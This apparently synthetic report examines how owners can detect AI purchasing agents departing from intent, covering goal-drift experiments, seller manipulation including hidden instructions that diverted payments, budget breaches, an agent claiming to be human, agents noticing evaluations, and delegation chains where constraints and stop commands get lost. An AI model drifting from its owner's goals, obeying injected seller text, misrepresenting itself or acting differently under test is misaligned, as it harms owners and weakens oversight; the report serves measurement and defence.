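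Short drills underestimate some costs. Four days without the agent would expose the missing skills and software problems that make up the $2 million in the example, but almost none of the $5 million in lost margin, because customers take longer than four days to move to a cheaper rival. To estimate the lost margin, the wholesaler could remove the agent from a few randomly chosen product lines for several months and compare them with the rest. It should also give staff little warning of drills, because real outages happen without warning.

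Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A company should therefore start its drills with purchases it can reverse, and confirm afterwards that every system has returned to normal. Gartner advises ranking processes by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on a particular model, which would help a company choose where to start.

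A regulator could publish the share of companies in an industry that have a working manual process. A written plan should not count, because Knight's staff were confident in their paperwork too. A better test is whether a company's staff have handled all its essential purchases without an agent for, say, a week in the past year. The regulator should also weight the result by spending. If 90 small companies pass and the ten largest fail, the unweighted share is 90%, but most of the industry's purchases may have no human fallback.

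If agents' spending grew tenfold and companies still recovered in four days, that would be evidence of ordinary delegation. If the usual recovery time rose from four days to four months, that would be evidence of lost control, though weaker evidence if companies had dropped their manual processes because several independent agents could take over immediately. A regulator could collect these figures by requiring every company to run drills. This would also remove part of the problem, because no company would lose business to its rivals for keeping its human buyers in practice.

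## Detecting spending that departs from the owner's intent

The hypothetical wholesaler's agent is assumed to misdirect $3 million a year. A real company would have to work out that figure from statements, which list what an agent bought but not why.

Suppose a dental practice tells its agent to buy gloves at a good price, expects to pay $100 a case, and finds a charge of $110. The agent may have made a random error, such as misreading a listing. It may have taken "a good price" to mean good value and bought thicker gloves, because the instructions were vague. It may have a stable bias towards whatever appears at the top of a page. The seller may have manipulated it with a line about 10,000 satisfied clinics. Or months of messages from staff who like premium gloves may have led the agent to put comfort ahead of price. This last possibility is goal drift, in which an agent moves away over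 time from the goal its owner gave it.

The account statement looks the same whichever of the five causes is responsible. The bank sources who described agents exceeding their customers' requests could have seen any of them. An owner can distinguish the causes only by looking at many purchases, or by changing something and watching what happens.

| Cause | Pattern over many purchases | What should remove it |
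|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mistakes scattered across sellers and dates | Checking each choice again |
| Vague instructions | Departures wherever the instructions leave room | More specific instructions |
| Stable bias | The same lean from the first purchase onwards | A different model, or hiding the feature that triggers the bias |
| Manipulation by sellers | Extra money goes to sellers who use a certain tactic | Removing the seller's wording or placement |
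| Goal drift | Small at first, larger as the agent's history builds up | A fresh start without the history |

Random error and vague instructions are weak evidence of lost control, since human buyers also misread things and misunderstand their bosses. Random errors can still be expensive. When the task is to find the cheapest supplier, every mistake raises the price, so the mistakes don't cancel out. A stable bias matters more if the owner doesn't know about it, or if agents at many companies share it. Spending then depends on something other than what buyers want, although nobody planned this, which is close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Manipulation gives sellers some of the owner's real authority. Goal drift is most directly relevant to loss of control, because the agent stops pursuing the owner's goal while it is still authorized to spend.

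### Goal drift in simulated trading

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They divided the available shares into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal could not serve the other. In each simulated three-month round, the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell.

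The agent also received messages that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to change. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions might read that rival funds were earning more, or get an email from an unhappy investor. Once it began to shift towards the other goal, it saw articles that praised the fund's new direction. Messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, honest and harmless, for instance with the argument that higher profits would help pensioners.

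The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it made when nobody was pressing it:

drift = share of budget invested towards the goal without pressure − share invested towards it under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget towards its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and an agent that invests a larger share under pressure scores 0.

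When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the original drift therefore probably came from vague instructions. A human fund manager might also compromise if investors kept complaining about pollution and the boss had never said to ignore them.

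A harder test used the firmer instructions throughout. The agent had to maximize profits temporarily, notice when the fund had grown large enough, and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. The agents were generally worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right ones. An owner looking for drift should therefore also check what an agent has failed to cancel, such as an express delivery plan it signed up for during one busy month.

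Arike and colleagues also investigated why agents drifted. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so the history's length alone did not explain it. When they filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, the agents tended to copy them. This suggests that agents repeat the pattern of their past actions, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

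### Whether newer models still drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used firm instructions and a slightly different score, based on what the agent held in each round. Under pressure alone, every newer model stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 rounds. Only GPT-4o mini, carried over from the older experiment, drifted.

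After GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds, a newer model took over the same fund and could see its full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The "thinking" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason at length before acting, usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the history included 32 rounds of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

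The 2025 finding therefore holds only in part. Pressure no longer changes these models' behavior much if their instructions are clear, but a history of bad decisions still affects many of them. This makes replacing the wholesaler's agent with a better one a less reliable remedy, because a new agent given two years of old orders to learn from might keep buying from the expensive suppliers. The wholesaler should test the replacement both with and without the old records.

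The result may depend heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent ranked patients by whether they had insurance, and most models recovered from a bad history much more easily. Ranking patients is simpler than managing a portfolio, and buying office supplies may be closer to the ranking task. Both simulations also had only two goals, whereas a purchasing agent has to weigh price, quality, delivery and anything else its owner cares about.

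Other work suggests looking for more than one kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between agents that no longer have the goal in their working context and agents that still have it but have lost track of what it applies to. A purchasing agent might forget a $200 limit, or remember it but apply it to the wrong order. Repeating the limit would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke some instructions much more readily than others, depending partly on how well the instructions fitted the values the agents had learned in training. If purchasing agents are similar, an owner should expect more drift from an order to buy the cheapest eggs than from an order to buy free-range ones.

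### Bias and manipulation in test shops

Stable biases are much easier to find than goal drift. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Because they made these changes at random, they could attribute differences in what the agents bought to the changes rather than to the quality of the products.

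Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product an estimated 4.5% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. Moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

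Labels also affected the agents' choices. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label lowered that to about 8% or 9%, while the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%. The agents also made mistakes that no preference could explain. When products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one in more than 63% of cases, and GPT-4.1 failed in about 9%. Missing a 1% discount costs an owner very little, and the agents made fewer such mistakes as the price gap grew.

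An owner looking for goal drift could easily mistake a model update for it. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. On a statement, this would look like a sudden change in the agent's choice of suppliers. The timing helps distinguish the two, because goal drift should build up gradually and at different times for different owners, while a model update affects every customer at once.

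Sellers can exploit such biases without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite a product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. One rewrite significantly raised sales in a quarter of the cases, and in one case by 23.6 percentage points.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures this kind of influence in money. The researchers gave agents two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. For each of six kinds of sentence, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the six looked equally powerful. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. These figures show how much a seller might be able to add to the price, not how much agents already overpay.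 Some of the sentences may also justify a higher price, since a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is useful information if it is true. The seven main models were mostly older ones such as GPT-4o.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in nine simulated marketplaces where each task had exactly one best product. Every task had two versions with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales tactics, including paid placement, fees that appear late and claims that stock is running out. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales tactics. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, was set to reason only briefly and fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

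Paid placement did the most damage of any single tactic. This fits with the mock shop, where the "Sponsored" label put agents off but a high position attracted them. Sellers who pay for a high position have to accept the label. In one test, Li and colleagues moved a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top. When the product was in its usual place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60.

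More reasoning helped in ordinary-sized shops, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90% despite the tactics. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, it failed in all 50 runs because it bought something acceptable from the first of 88 pages and looked no further. But when the researchers made the agent write down the owner's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying, it succeeded 80% of the time. This favours the ordinary-delegation reading, because someone who knows about such a failure can do a lot to correct it. The failures may also be less serious than the scores suggest, since an agent that buys the second-best of 2,112 products counts as having failed.

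In the same experiments, researchers asked agents for a product with two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Agents mostly prioritized whichever quality came first, and reversing the order changed what they bought. An owner can run a similar test by rewording a request without changing its meaning. If the agent then buys something else, the instructions were probably too vague.

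### Markets and negotiations between agents

Biases can also come from the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and talked to agents representing the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted as a success only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and a lower price made it better.

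When the market's search function supplied the three best matches, the best agents came close to the ideal result. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. When offers differed only in arrival time, agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time. A business that answered first usually made 10 to 30 times as many sales as one that answered third.

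Bansal and colleagues also had businesses try to manipulate the agents with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may be harder to deceive outright, but Sonnet 4.5 also had one of the strongest preferences for the first offer it received. An owner who tested it only for resistance to fraud would miss that bias.

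A broken budget is the easiest departure to detect when agents bargain over a price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property, with five budgets for each product. The share of cases in which buying agents exceeded their budgets ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. All of these breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly found that more capable models were better at avoiding deals that lost money for their own side.

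A mandate with a fixed limit should block most of these payments, as long as someone other than the agent enforces it. An owner can learn more by counting the agent's offers as well as its purchases, because an offer that doesn't lead to a sale won't appear on an account statement. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, treats an offer above the buyer's limit as a serious violation even if no sale follows.

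Spending limits don't stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents with more to spend bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points larger at the best budget level than at the worst. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Even in successful deals, weak buying agents paid about 1% to 2% more than a strong one did against the same strong seller. An owner would have trouble noticing such a small difference. The models tested are now old, so the figures are a better guide to what to look for than to how today's agents behave.

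### Shops that agents run

Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent's instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent lost money. Anthropic later said that employees had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

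The instructions were clear about profit, so vagueness doesn't explain the cheap cubes well. Manipulation is a better explanation, although here it came from the customers. The agent probably also had a stable bias toward pleasing people, which would have made it easy to manipulate. A month of losses isn't enough to show goal drift, because the customers may have become better at getting discounts. Repeating one customer's request word for word at the start and end of the month would have helped to distinguish the two.

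In a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and put another agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shopkeeper. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop moved towards profit, though the agents still had serious flaws. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

Andon Labs has since expanded its trials beyond the office. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna, with a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by June the trials had grown to include AI-run stores and cafes. This growth is a sign of Andon Labs' confidence and its interest in publicity, but it doesn't show whether the agents buy what their owner would want. A useful trial would give a human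 manager a similar shop and the same budget, then compare the manager's orders with the agent's.

### How an owner can test an agent

An owner can start by comparing the agent's choices with their own. The dental practice might pick 50 of the agent's purchases at random each year. On the day of each purchase, someone who doesn't know what the agent bought gets the same request and chooses a product. The practice then compares the two products on price and quality. This person should run their own search instead of choosing from the agent's shortlist, because an agent that stopped at page 1 of 88 may have left the best product off it.

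People's choices vary as well, so the owner should get some of the practice requests twice, a few weeks apart. If they repeat their own choice 80% of the time and match the agent's 75% of the time, they agree with the agent almost as often as they agree with themselves. People may also share the agent's biases, such as a preference for whatever comes first, so it helps to show the owner both products afterwards, with prices but without saying who chose which, and ask which they would rather have.

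This comparison assumes that the practice needed to buy something. To test this, a program can randomly hold back some of the agent's orders before payment, and the practice can check whether staff ask for the items. Suppose the program holds back 200 routine orders for two weeks, and staff ask for 150 of the items. About 25% of the orders were then unnecessary, at least for those two weeks, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The practice should exclude anything that would be dangerous to run short of, such as anaesthetic. It should also tell staff that they can ask for missing items, because otherwise they may go without things they need and the practice will wrongly count those orders as unnecessary.

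Neither test is good at revealing why an agent bought the wrong thing. To investigate the cause, the owner can give the agent the same tasks repeatedly. The practice saves a copy of a shop's pages and writes 20 requests. Every month it gives the requests to two copies of the agent, one with no history and one with the full history of the agent that does its buying. It repeats each request several times with the products in a different order, and makes sure that no real payment goes through.

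If both copies overpay by the same amount from the first month, the cause is probably a stable bias or vague instructions, and the practice should be able to tell which by rewriting the instructions. If both change suddenly in the same month, the provider has probably updated the model. If the fresh copy stays accurate while the other gets steadily worse, that is good evidence of goal drift. To check for manipulation, the practice can remove the sellers' claims and promotions and see whether the choices improve. Mistakes that vary between repetitions without a pattern are most likely random.

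An agent may behave differently if it recognizes one of these tests. Menon and colleagues found that some agents appeared to notice they were being evaluated. Over time, saved pages will also stop resembling the shops the agent uses. The owner should therefore keep checking real purchases too.

### How many purchases it takes

Small biases are hard to see because prices vary for many innocent reasons. Suppose an owner compares each price the agent paid with a fair benchmark, such as what other shops charged for the same item that day. The differences have a standard deviation of 20%, a measure of their typical spread, and the agent overpays by 2% on average. The number of purchases that would bring the usual 95% margin of error down to 2% is

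*n* = (1.96 × 20% ÷ 2%)² ≈ 384

An owner who makes ten purchases a month would need more than three years to reach 384 purchases. Even then, if the agent really overpays by 2%, the owner has only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 purchases.

Detecting goal drift takes longer still, because the owner has to estimate the agent's average overpayment in two periods and show that it has risen. Measuring a 2% change with a 2% margin of error takes about 768 purchases in each period.

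| What the owner is looking for | Spread in prices | Purchases needed | Time at ten a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% average bias | 20% | 15 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 2% average bias | 20% | 384 | 3 years, 2 months |
| 2% bias, with an 80% chance of finding it | 20% | 785 | 6 years, 6 months |
| 2% change between two periods | 20% | 1,537 | nearly 13 years |
| 2% average bias, with a closer benchmark | 5% | 24 | 2 to 3 months |

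In the most encouraging case, shown in the last row, the owner's blind choices closely match what the agent should have bought. The spread may then fall to 5%, in which case 24 comparisons are enough to reduce the margin of error to 2%. Researchers can avoid the wait by using test shops, where they can simulate thousands of purchases.

A provider could also find the bias quickly by pooling its customers' records. If 10,000 customers each make ten purchases a month, the provider collects 384 purchases in less than three hours. In practice it would need more, because customers who buy the same product on the same day are likely to share pricing quirks. Collecting enough would still probably take days rather than years.

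Pooling can also hide differences between customers. If the agent overpays by 4% for half its customers and by nothing for the rest, the average is still 2%, which is half the rate for the affected customers. The negotiation experiments give a reason to expect such differences, since agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard. The provider should therefore compare groups of customers as well as check the total. A provider that profits from where its agents send customers may not want to look, so banks or consumer groups would be a useful alternative.

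### When the owner's intentions change

All these methods compare purchases with what the owner wants, and owners change their minds. A practice that told its agent in January to buy the cheapest gloves may decide in June that the staff deserve better ones. If the agent then buys better gloves, a test based on the January instructions would wrongly report goal drift.

An agent that never drifts from its original goal can be just as bad for this owner. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents maximize profits for 15 rounds and then rewrote the standing instructions to make lower emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. On an account statement, this would look like an agent ignoring its owner, even though only the owner's goal had changed.

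The practice can handle most of this by dating its instructions and comparing each purchase with both the current instructions and what the owner chooses that day without seeing the agent's choice. If the agent follows the January instructions but the owner now chooses differently, the instructions are out of date. If the agent departs from the instructions but matches the owner's current choice, it may have adapted sensibly, but the owner should still decide whether it had permission to. A purchase that matches neither needs an explanation.

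Detection is harder if the agent has changed what the owner wants. After a year of expensive coffee, an office may come to prefer it, and its blind choices will then match the agent's. This may be harmless, since people also discover things they like through friends and shop assistants, but it could hide the agent's growing influence over what owners want. With its customers' consent, a provider could test for this by having agents buy each office one of two similar coffees, chosen at random. If most offices later preferred the coffee they had been given, the agents' choices would be shaping the preferences they were supposed to follow. A single owner can't run this test, but they can write down what they want and what they would pay for it before the agent starts, then reread the note a year later.

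## Agents that hire other agents

The dental practice's tests assume that one agent does all the buying. But many agents can hand over part of their task and authority to another agent, which may pass some of it on again, forming a delegation chain. The owner may not know that these hired agents, called sub-agents, exist.

### One booking through three agents

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes credentials for AI agents, describes a coordinator called Atlas that books travel by assigning flights to an agent called Skyway and hotels to one called Haven. Suppose a company asks Atlas to arrange travel for six people to a conference in Lisbon, and Haven hires another agent that specializes in discounts. The table traces the hotel booking, using invented instructions and figures.

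| Link | Instruction | Budget | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to Atlas | Send six people to Lisbon, and book nothing non-refundable until our client confirms the dates | $9,000 | Book flights and hotels |
| Atlas to Haven | Six rooms near the venue for three nights; the client has yet to confirm the dates | $4,000 | Book hotels |
| Haven to the discount agent | Six rooms near the venue for three nights at the lowest price | $4,000 | Pay one hotel |

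The discount agent pays $3,100 for six non-refundable rooms, although the company told Atlas not to buy non-refundable ones. Every agent stayed within its budget and authority, but Atlas relayed the company's condition to Haven as a remark rather than a requirement, and Haven did not pass it on.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss in made-up office tasks. One model identified a missing step that had to happen before work could continue, such as a security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another acted on it without seeing the full record. When the handoff carried the finding unchanged, the acting model never did anything forbidden. After a simulated series of summaries, 97% of handoffs no longer treated the missing step as a reason to stop, and the acting model took a forbidden action 32% of the time. When the handoff left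 the missing step for someone else to deal with, the model took a forbidden action 61% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because the acting model had instructions not to let a mere caveat stop it. The effects of the repairs are more informative. In one test, adding back a label with an instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding back only the missing requirement left them at 73%. Atlas should therefore have told Haven which actions the unconfirmed dates ruled out.

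A sub-agent often has no way to get information that the main agent leaves out of its brief. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for online research, the brief is the only context a sub-agent receives, and the main agent can't watch the sub-agent work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had agents build software through a coding sub-agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the main agent had a necessary detail but never passed it on.

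Information also gets lost when sub-agents report back to the main agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a sub-agent that cannot open the World Bank's website because the site bars bots. Unless the sub-agent reports the block, the main agent has no indication that the search failed. In another case, a sub-agent correctly dated a novel to 2016, and the main agent replaced that date with 2022.

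### How losses multiply

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, studied the same problem in companies. He argued that firms cannot grow without limit because the people at the top lose control as orders and information pass through more layers. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 people had each redrawn the previous version.

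In Williamson's model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If *a* is the same at every link, the fraction that survives *n* links is

*A* = *a*ⁿ

Williamson counted levels of staff, and a firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between them. If each link preserves 95% of the owner's intent, about 77% survives five links and about 60% survives ten.

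The one rough measurement of *a* for AI agents comes from *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026). The paper analyzed 1,012 records of agents working together on benchmark tasks and estimated that 93.9% of briefs produced work that matched the request.

| Intent kept at each link | After 2 links | After 5 links | After 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
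| 93.9% (He's estimate) | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

He's estimate rests mainly on one of the systems in the sample. It also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the sub-agent usually still returns something useful. The true figure may well be higher. The records come from tests, not from agents spending money.

The formula assumes that losses at different links are independent and that nobody repairs them later. Over ten links, 95% of the instruction survives if every link would drop the same 5%, but only 50% survives if every link drops a different 5%. Agents built on the same model may tend to overlook the same things, which would make the formula too pessimistic.

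Adding a layer can be worthwhile even if some intent is lost. In Williamson's model, if each manager supervises five people, another layer multiplies the workforce by five and useful output by 5*a*, or 4.75 if *a* is 95%. The firm gets a little less of what it wants from each worker but far more in total, although it must pay the extra staff. An owner who hires one agent that hires five others could sensibly make the same trade.

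### Checking against the original request

The economists Marris and Mueller disputed Williamson's result, arguing that effective monitoring could keep errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. Their reply holds for an agent that sees only the brief it received, but not for someone who still has the owner's first instruction.

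Suppose a checker compares the final booking with that instruction before anyone pays, catches a fraction *c* of the departures, and has them corrected. The share of intent in the final result is then

*a*ⁿ + (1 − *a*ⁿ)*c*

If the checker catches 80% of departures and *a* is 95%, the result is about 95% after five links and 92% after ten. The result cannot fall below 80%, however long the chain gets, because a single comparison covers the losses from every link. In the Lisbon case, a checker with the company's original request would only have to notice the word "non-refundable".

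*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that at least one agent in a chain verify the work against an independent source. Like any check on an agent's spending, this verification has to happen before the payment and should not miss the same errors the agents miss.

Some departures also don't show in the final result. If Haven chose a hotel because it pays commission, the booking might still meet every term of the request. Human organizations have a similar difficulty. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments and found that control based on results passed through three levels of management with relatively little loss, but control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency between levels. A company can probably enforce "refundable rooms under $4,000" through a long chain more easily than "treat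 hotels fairly".

### Credentials that shrink and records that grow

A sub-agent needs credentials that limit what it can do if it is hijacked, because a check at the end does not restrict it in the meantime.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies an AI agent and the person it acts for, and lists what the agent may do. A shop or a second agent could verify these details before dealing with the first one. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone connect an app to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity.

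When an agent delegates, it should pass on only the authority that the sub-task needs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this privilege attenuation. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a format for it. An agent could create a credential for its sub-agent without contacting a central server, but only with authority no broader than its own. The original credential would also limit the chain's length and lifetime. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) has similar rules. Both it and Niyikiza's document are drafts, and Niyikiza's is an individual submission with no formal standing as a standard.

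Narrowing each credential does not by itself protect the total budget. Atlas could give three hotel agents $4,000 each, and together they could spend $12,000, even though each credential is narrower than Atlas's own $9,000 one. Someone has to keep a running total or divide the money in advance. A narrow credential also doesn't ensure that a payment matches the intent of the request. The discount agent was allowed to pay one hotel up to $4,000, and its payment stayed within those terms.

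Signed records can show who passed what to whom. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the credential itself carry a verifiable history of every delegation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar approach to monitoring. Haven would check the discount agent's work and send Atlas a signed report, and Atlas would judge whether Haven was good at checking. The company would not have to inspect every sub-agent, but the signature would prove only that Haven made the report, not that it checked the work carefully.

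### Revocation that reaches the last agent

The discount agent might keep buying even after the company revokes Atlas's mandate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this problem "largely unsolved". If agents can create credentials for one another without contacting a server, the owner may have no immediate way to tell agents further down the chain that it has withdrawn permission.

One remedy is for the seller to check every credential in the chain before accepting payment. The *Crypto-bound* proposal notes that this lets an owner cut off any branch, but each purchase takes longer as the chain grows. Another is to make credentials expire after, say, five minutes unless the agent renews them.

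Even when each credential is short-lived, a chain of agents can take a long time to stop. Suppose the company revokes Atlas just after Atlas renews. Atlas can work for five more minutes and, at the last moment, renew Haven for another five. Haven can do the same for the discount agent, which then stops after 15 minutes. At $80 a minute, it could spend $1,200. If no credential may outlast the one above it, as the Task Force's draft requires, every agent stops within five minutes and the discount agent can spend at most $400.

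Fast agents can do a lot even in five minutes, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also suggests limiting how many actions an agent can take. A hotel agent with permission for one purchase can't make a second, even if the revocation never reaches it.

Revocation gets more complicated when an agent works for several others. *VERA* (2026) describes a task agent that gets its authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Most existing methods cancel an agent's whole credential, but the owner may want to cancel only one of these links. In the travel case, the discount agent may serve hundreds of other customers. The company needs to stop the agent from spending its money without interrupting those customers' bookings.

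Even a stop command within one system may not reach every branch. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none fully enforced pauses, cancellations and time limits. In a recurring fault, one branch paused for human approval while another went ahead. Confirmation messages can also mislead owners. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, points out that a record of sending a stop command doesn't prove that it was received or applied, and that a missing reply doesn't prove that it wasn't.

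### Who answers for a sub-agent

Human agents usually need permission to pass their job to someone else. According to *agency basic law*, a primer by the law firm Stimmel Law, this permission must be explicit unless custom or the nature of the business implies it. Each appointment then creates its own legal relationship. The agent who appointed a subagent is generally responsible to the principal, the person at the top of the chain, for the subagent's conduct.

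These rules concern people and companies, not software. In *Agentic AI Part II*, another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects courts not to treat AI agents as independent legal actors, since they cannot pay damages or appear in court. The company that paid for the wrong rooms would have to bring its claim against a person or a business, such as the provider of Atlas, Haven or the discount agent.

If one provider supplies all three agents, the company at least knows whom to pursue. If there are three providers, Tomašev and colleagues would have liability follow the contracts, so the company would claim from Atlas's provider, which would claim from Haven's, which would claim from the discount agent's. But contracts often cap liability. If Haven's terms limit claims to $200, Atlas's provider could owe the company $3,100 and recover only $200, which would give it a good reason to choose hotel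 agents carefully. If Atlas's terms contain the same cap, the company bears $2,900 of the loss and Atlas's provider has much less reason to choose carefully.

Since January, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Srinivasan adds that such liability rules assume that a person authorized a specific system and that its developer is identifiable. Both assumptions may fail in a long chain of agents, since the company authorized Atlas but had never heard of the discount agent.

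Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for such cases. At certain points in a chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Since software can't pay damages, its provider would have to accept that liability. This would give owners someone to sue, but providers would probably charge for the risk.

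### The comparison with subcontractors

People who see agent spending as ordinary delegation can reply that companies have managed long chains of contractors for centuries. A homeowner who wants a new kitchen hires a builder, who hires an electrician, who buys cable from a wholesaler. The homeowner may never meet the electrician but doesn't feel they have lost control over the kitchen. The builder answers for the work, and the homeowner can compare the finished kitchen with the plans.

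The comparison works well when one provider's agent divides a task among its own sub-agents. The provider is then like a builder with a crew, and it can log, limit and stop all the agents. The comparison also works fairly well between established companies with contracts and assets, whether people or agents do the work.

The comparison with subcontracting is weaker when agents hire strangers. A builder chooses an electrician over days, partly on reputation, and the electrician could lose their licence. Atlas may choose Haven in a second, and a sub-agent that exists for two minutes has no reputation unless someone records one for its provider. Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates, reputation records and deposits that an agent forfeits if it fails. Their paper is a design for such a market, so it can't show that agents already have the safeguards that make subcontracting manageable.

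Human subcontractors also ask questions when instructions seem wrong. An electrician told to put a socket above the bath would phone the builder. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a misunderstanding passes quickly down the chain. Companies can test for this by planting ambiguous instructions and counting how often sub-agents ask about them before paying. If agents ask roughly as often as human suppliers do, the comparison with human subcontracting becomes a good deal stronger.

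### How long the chains are

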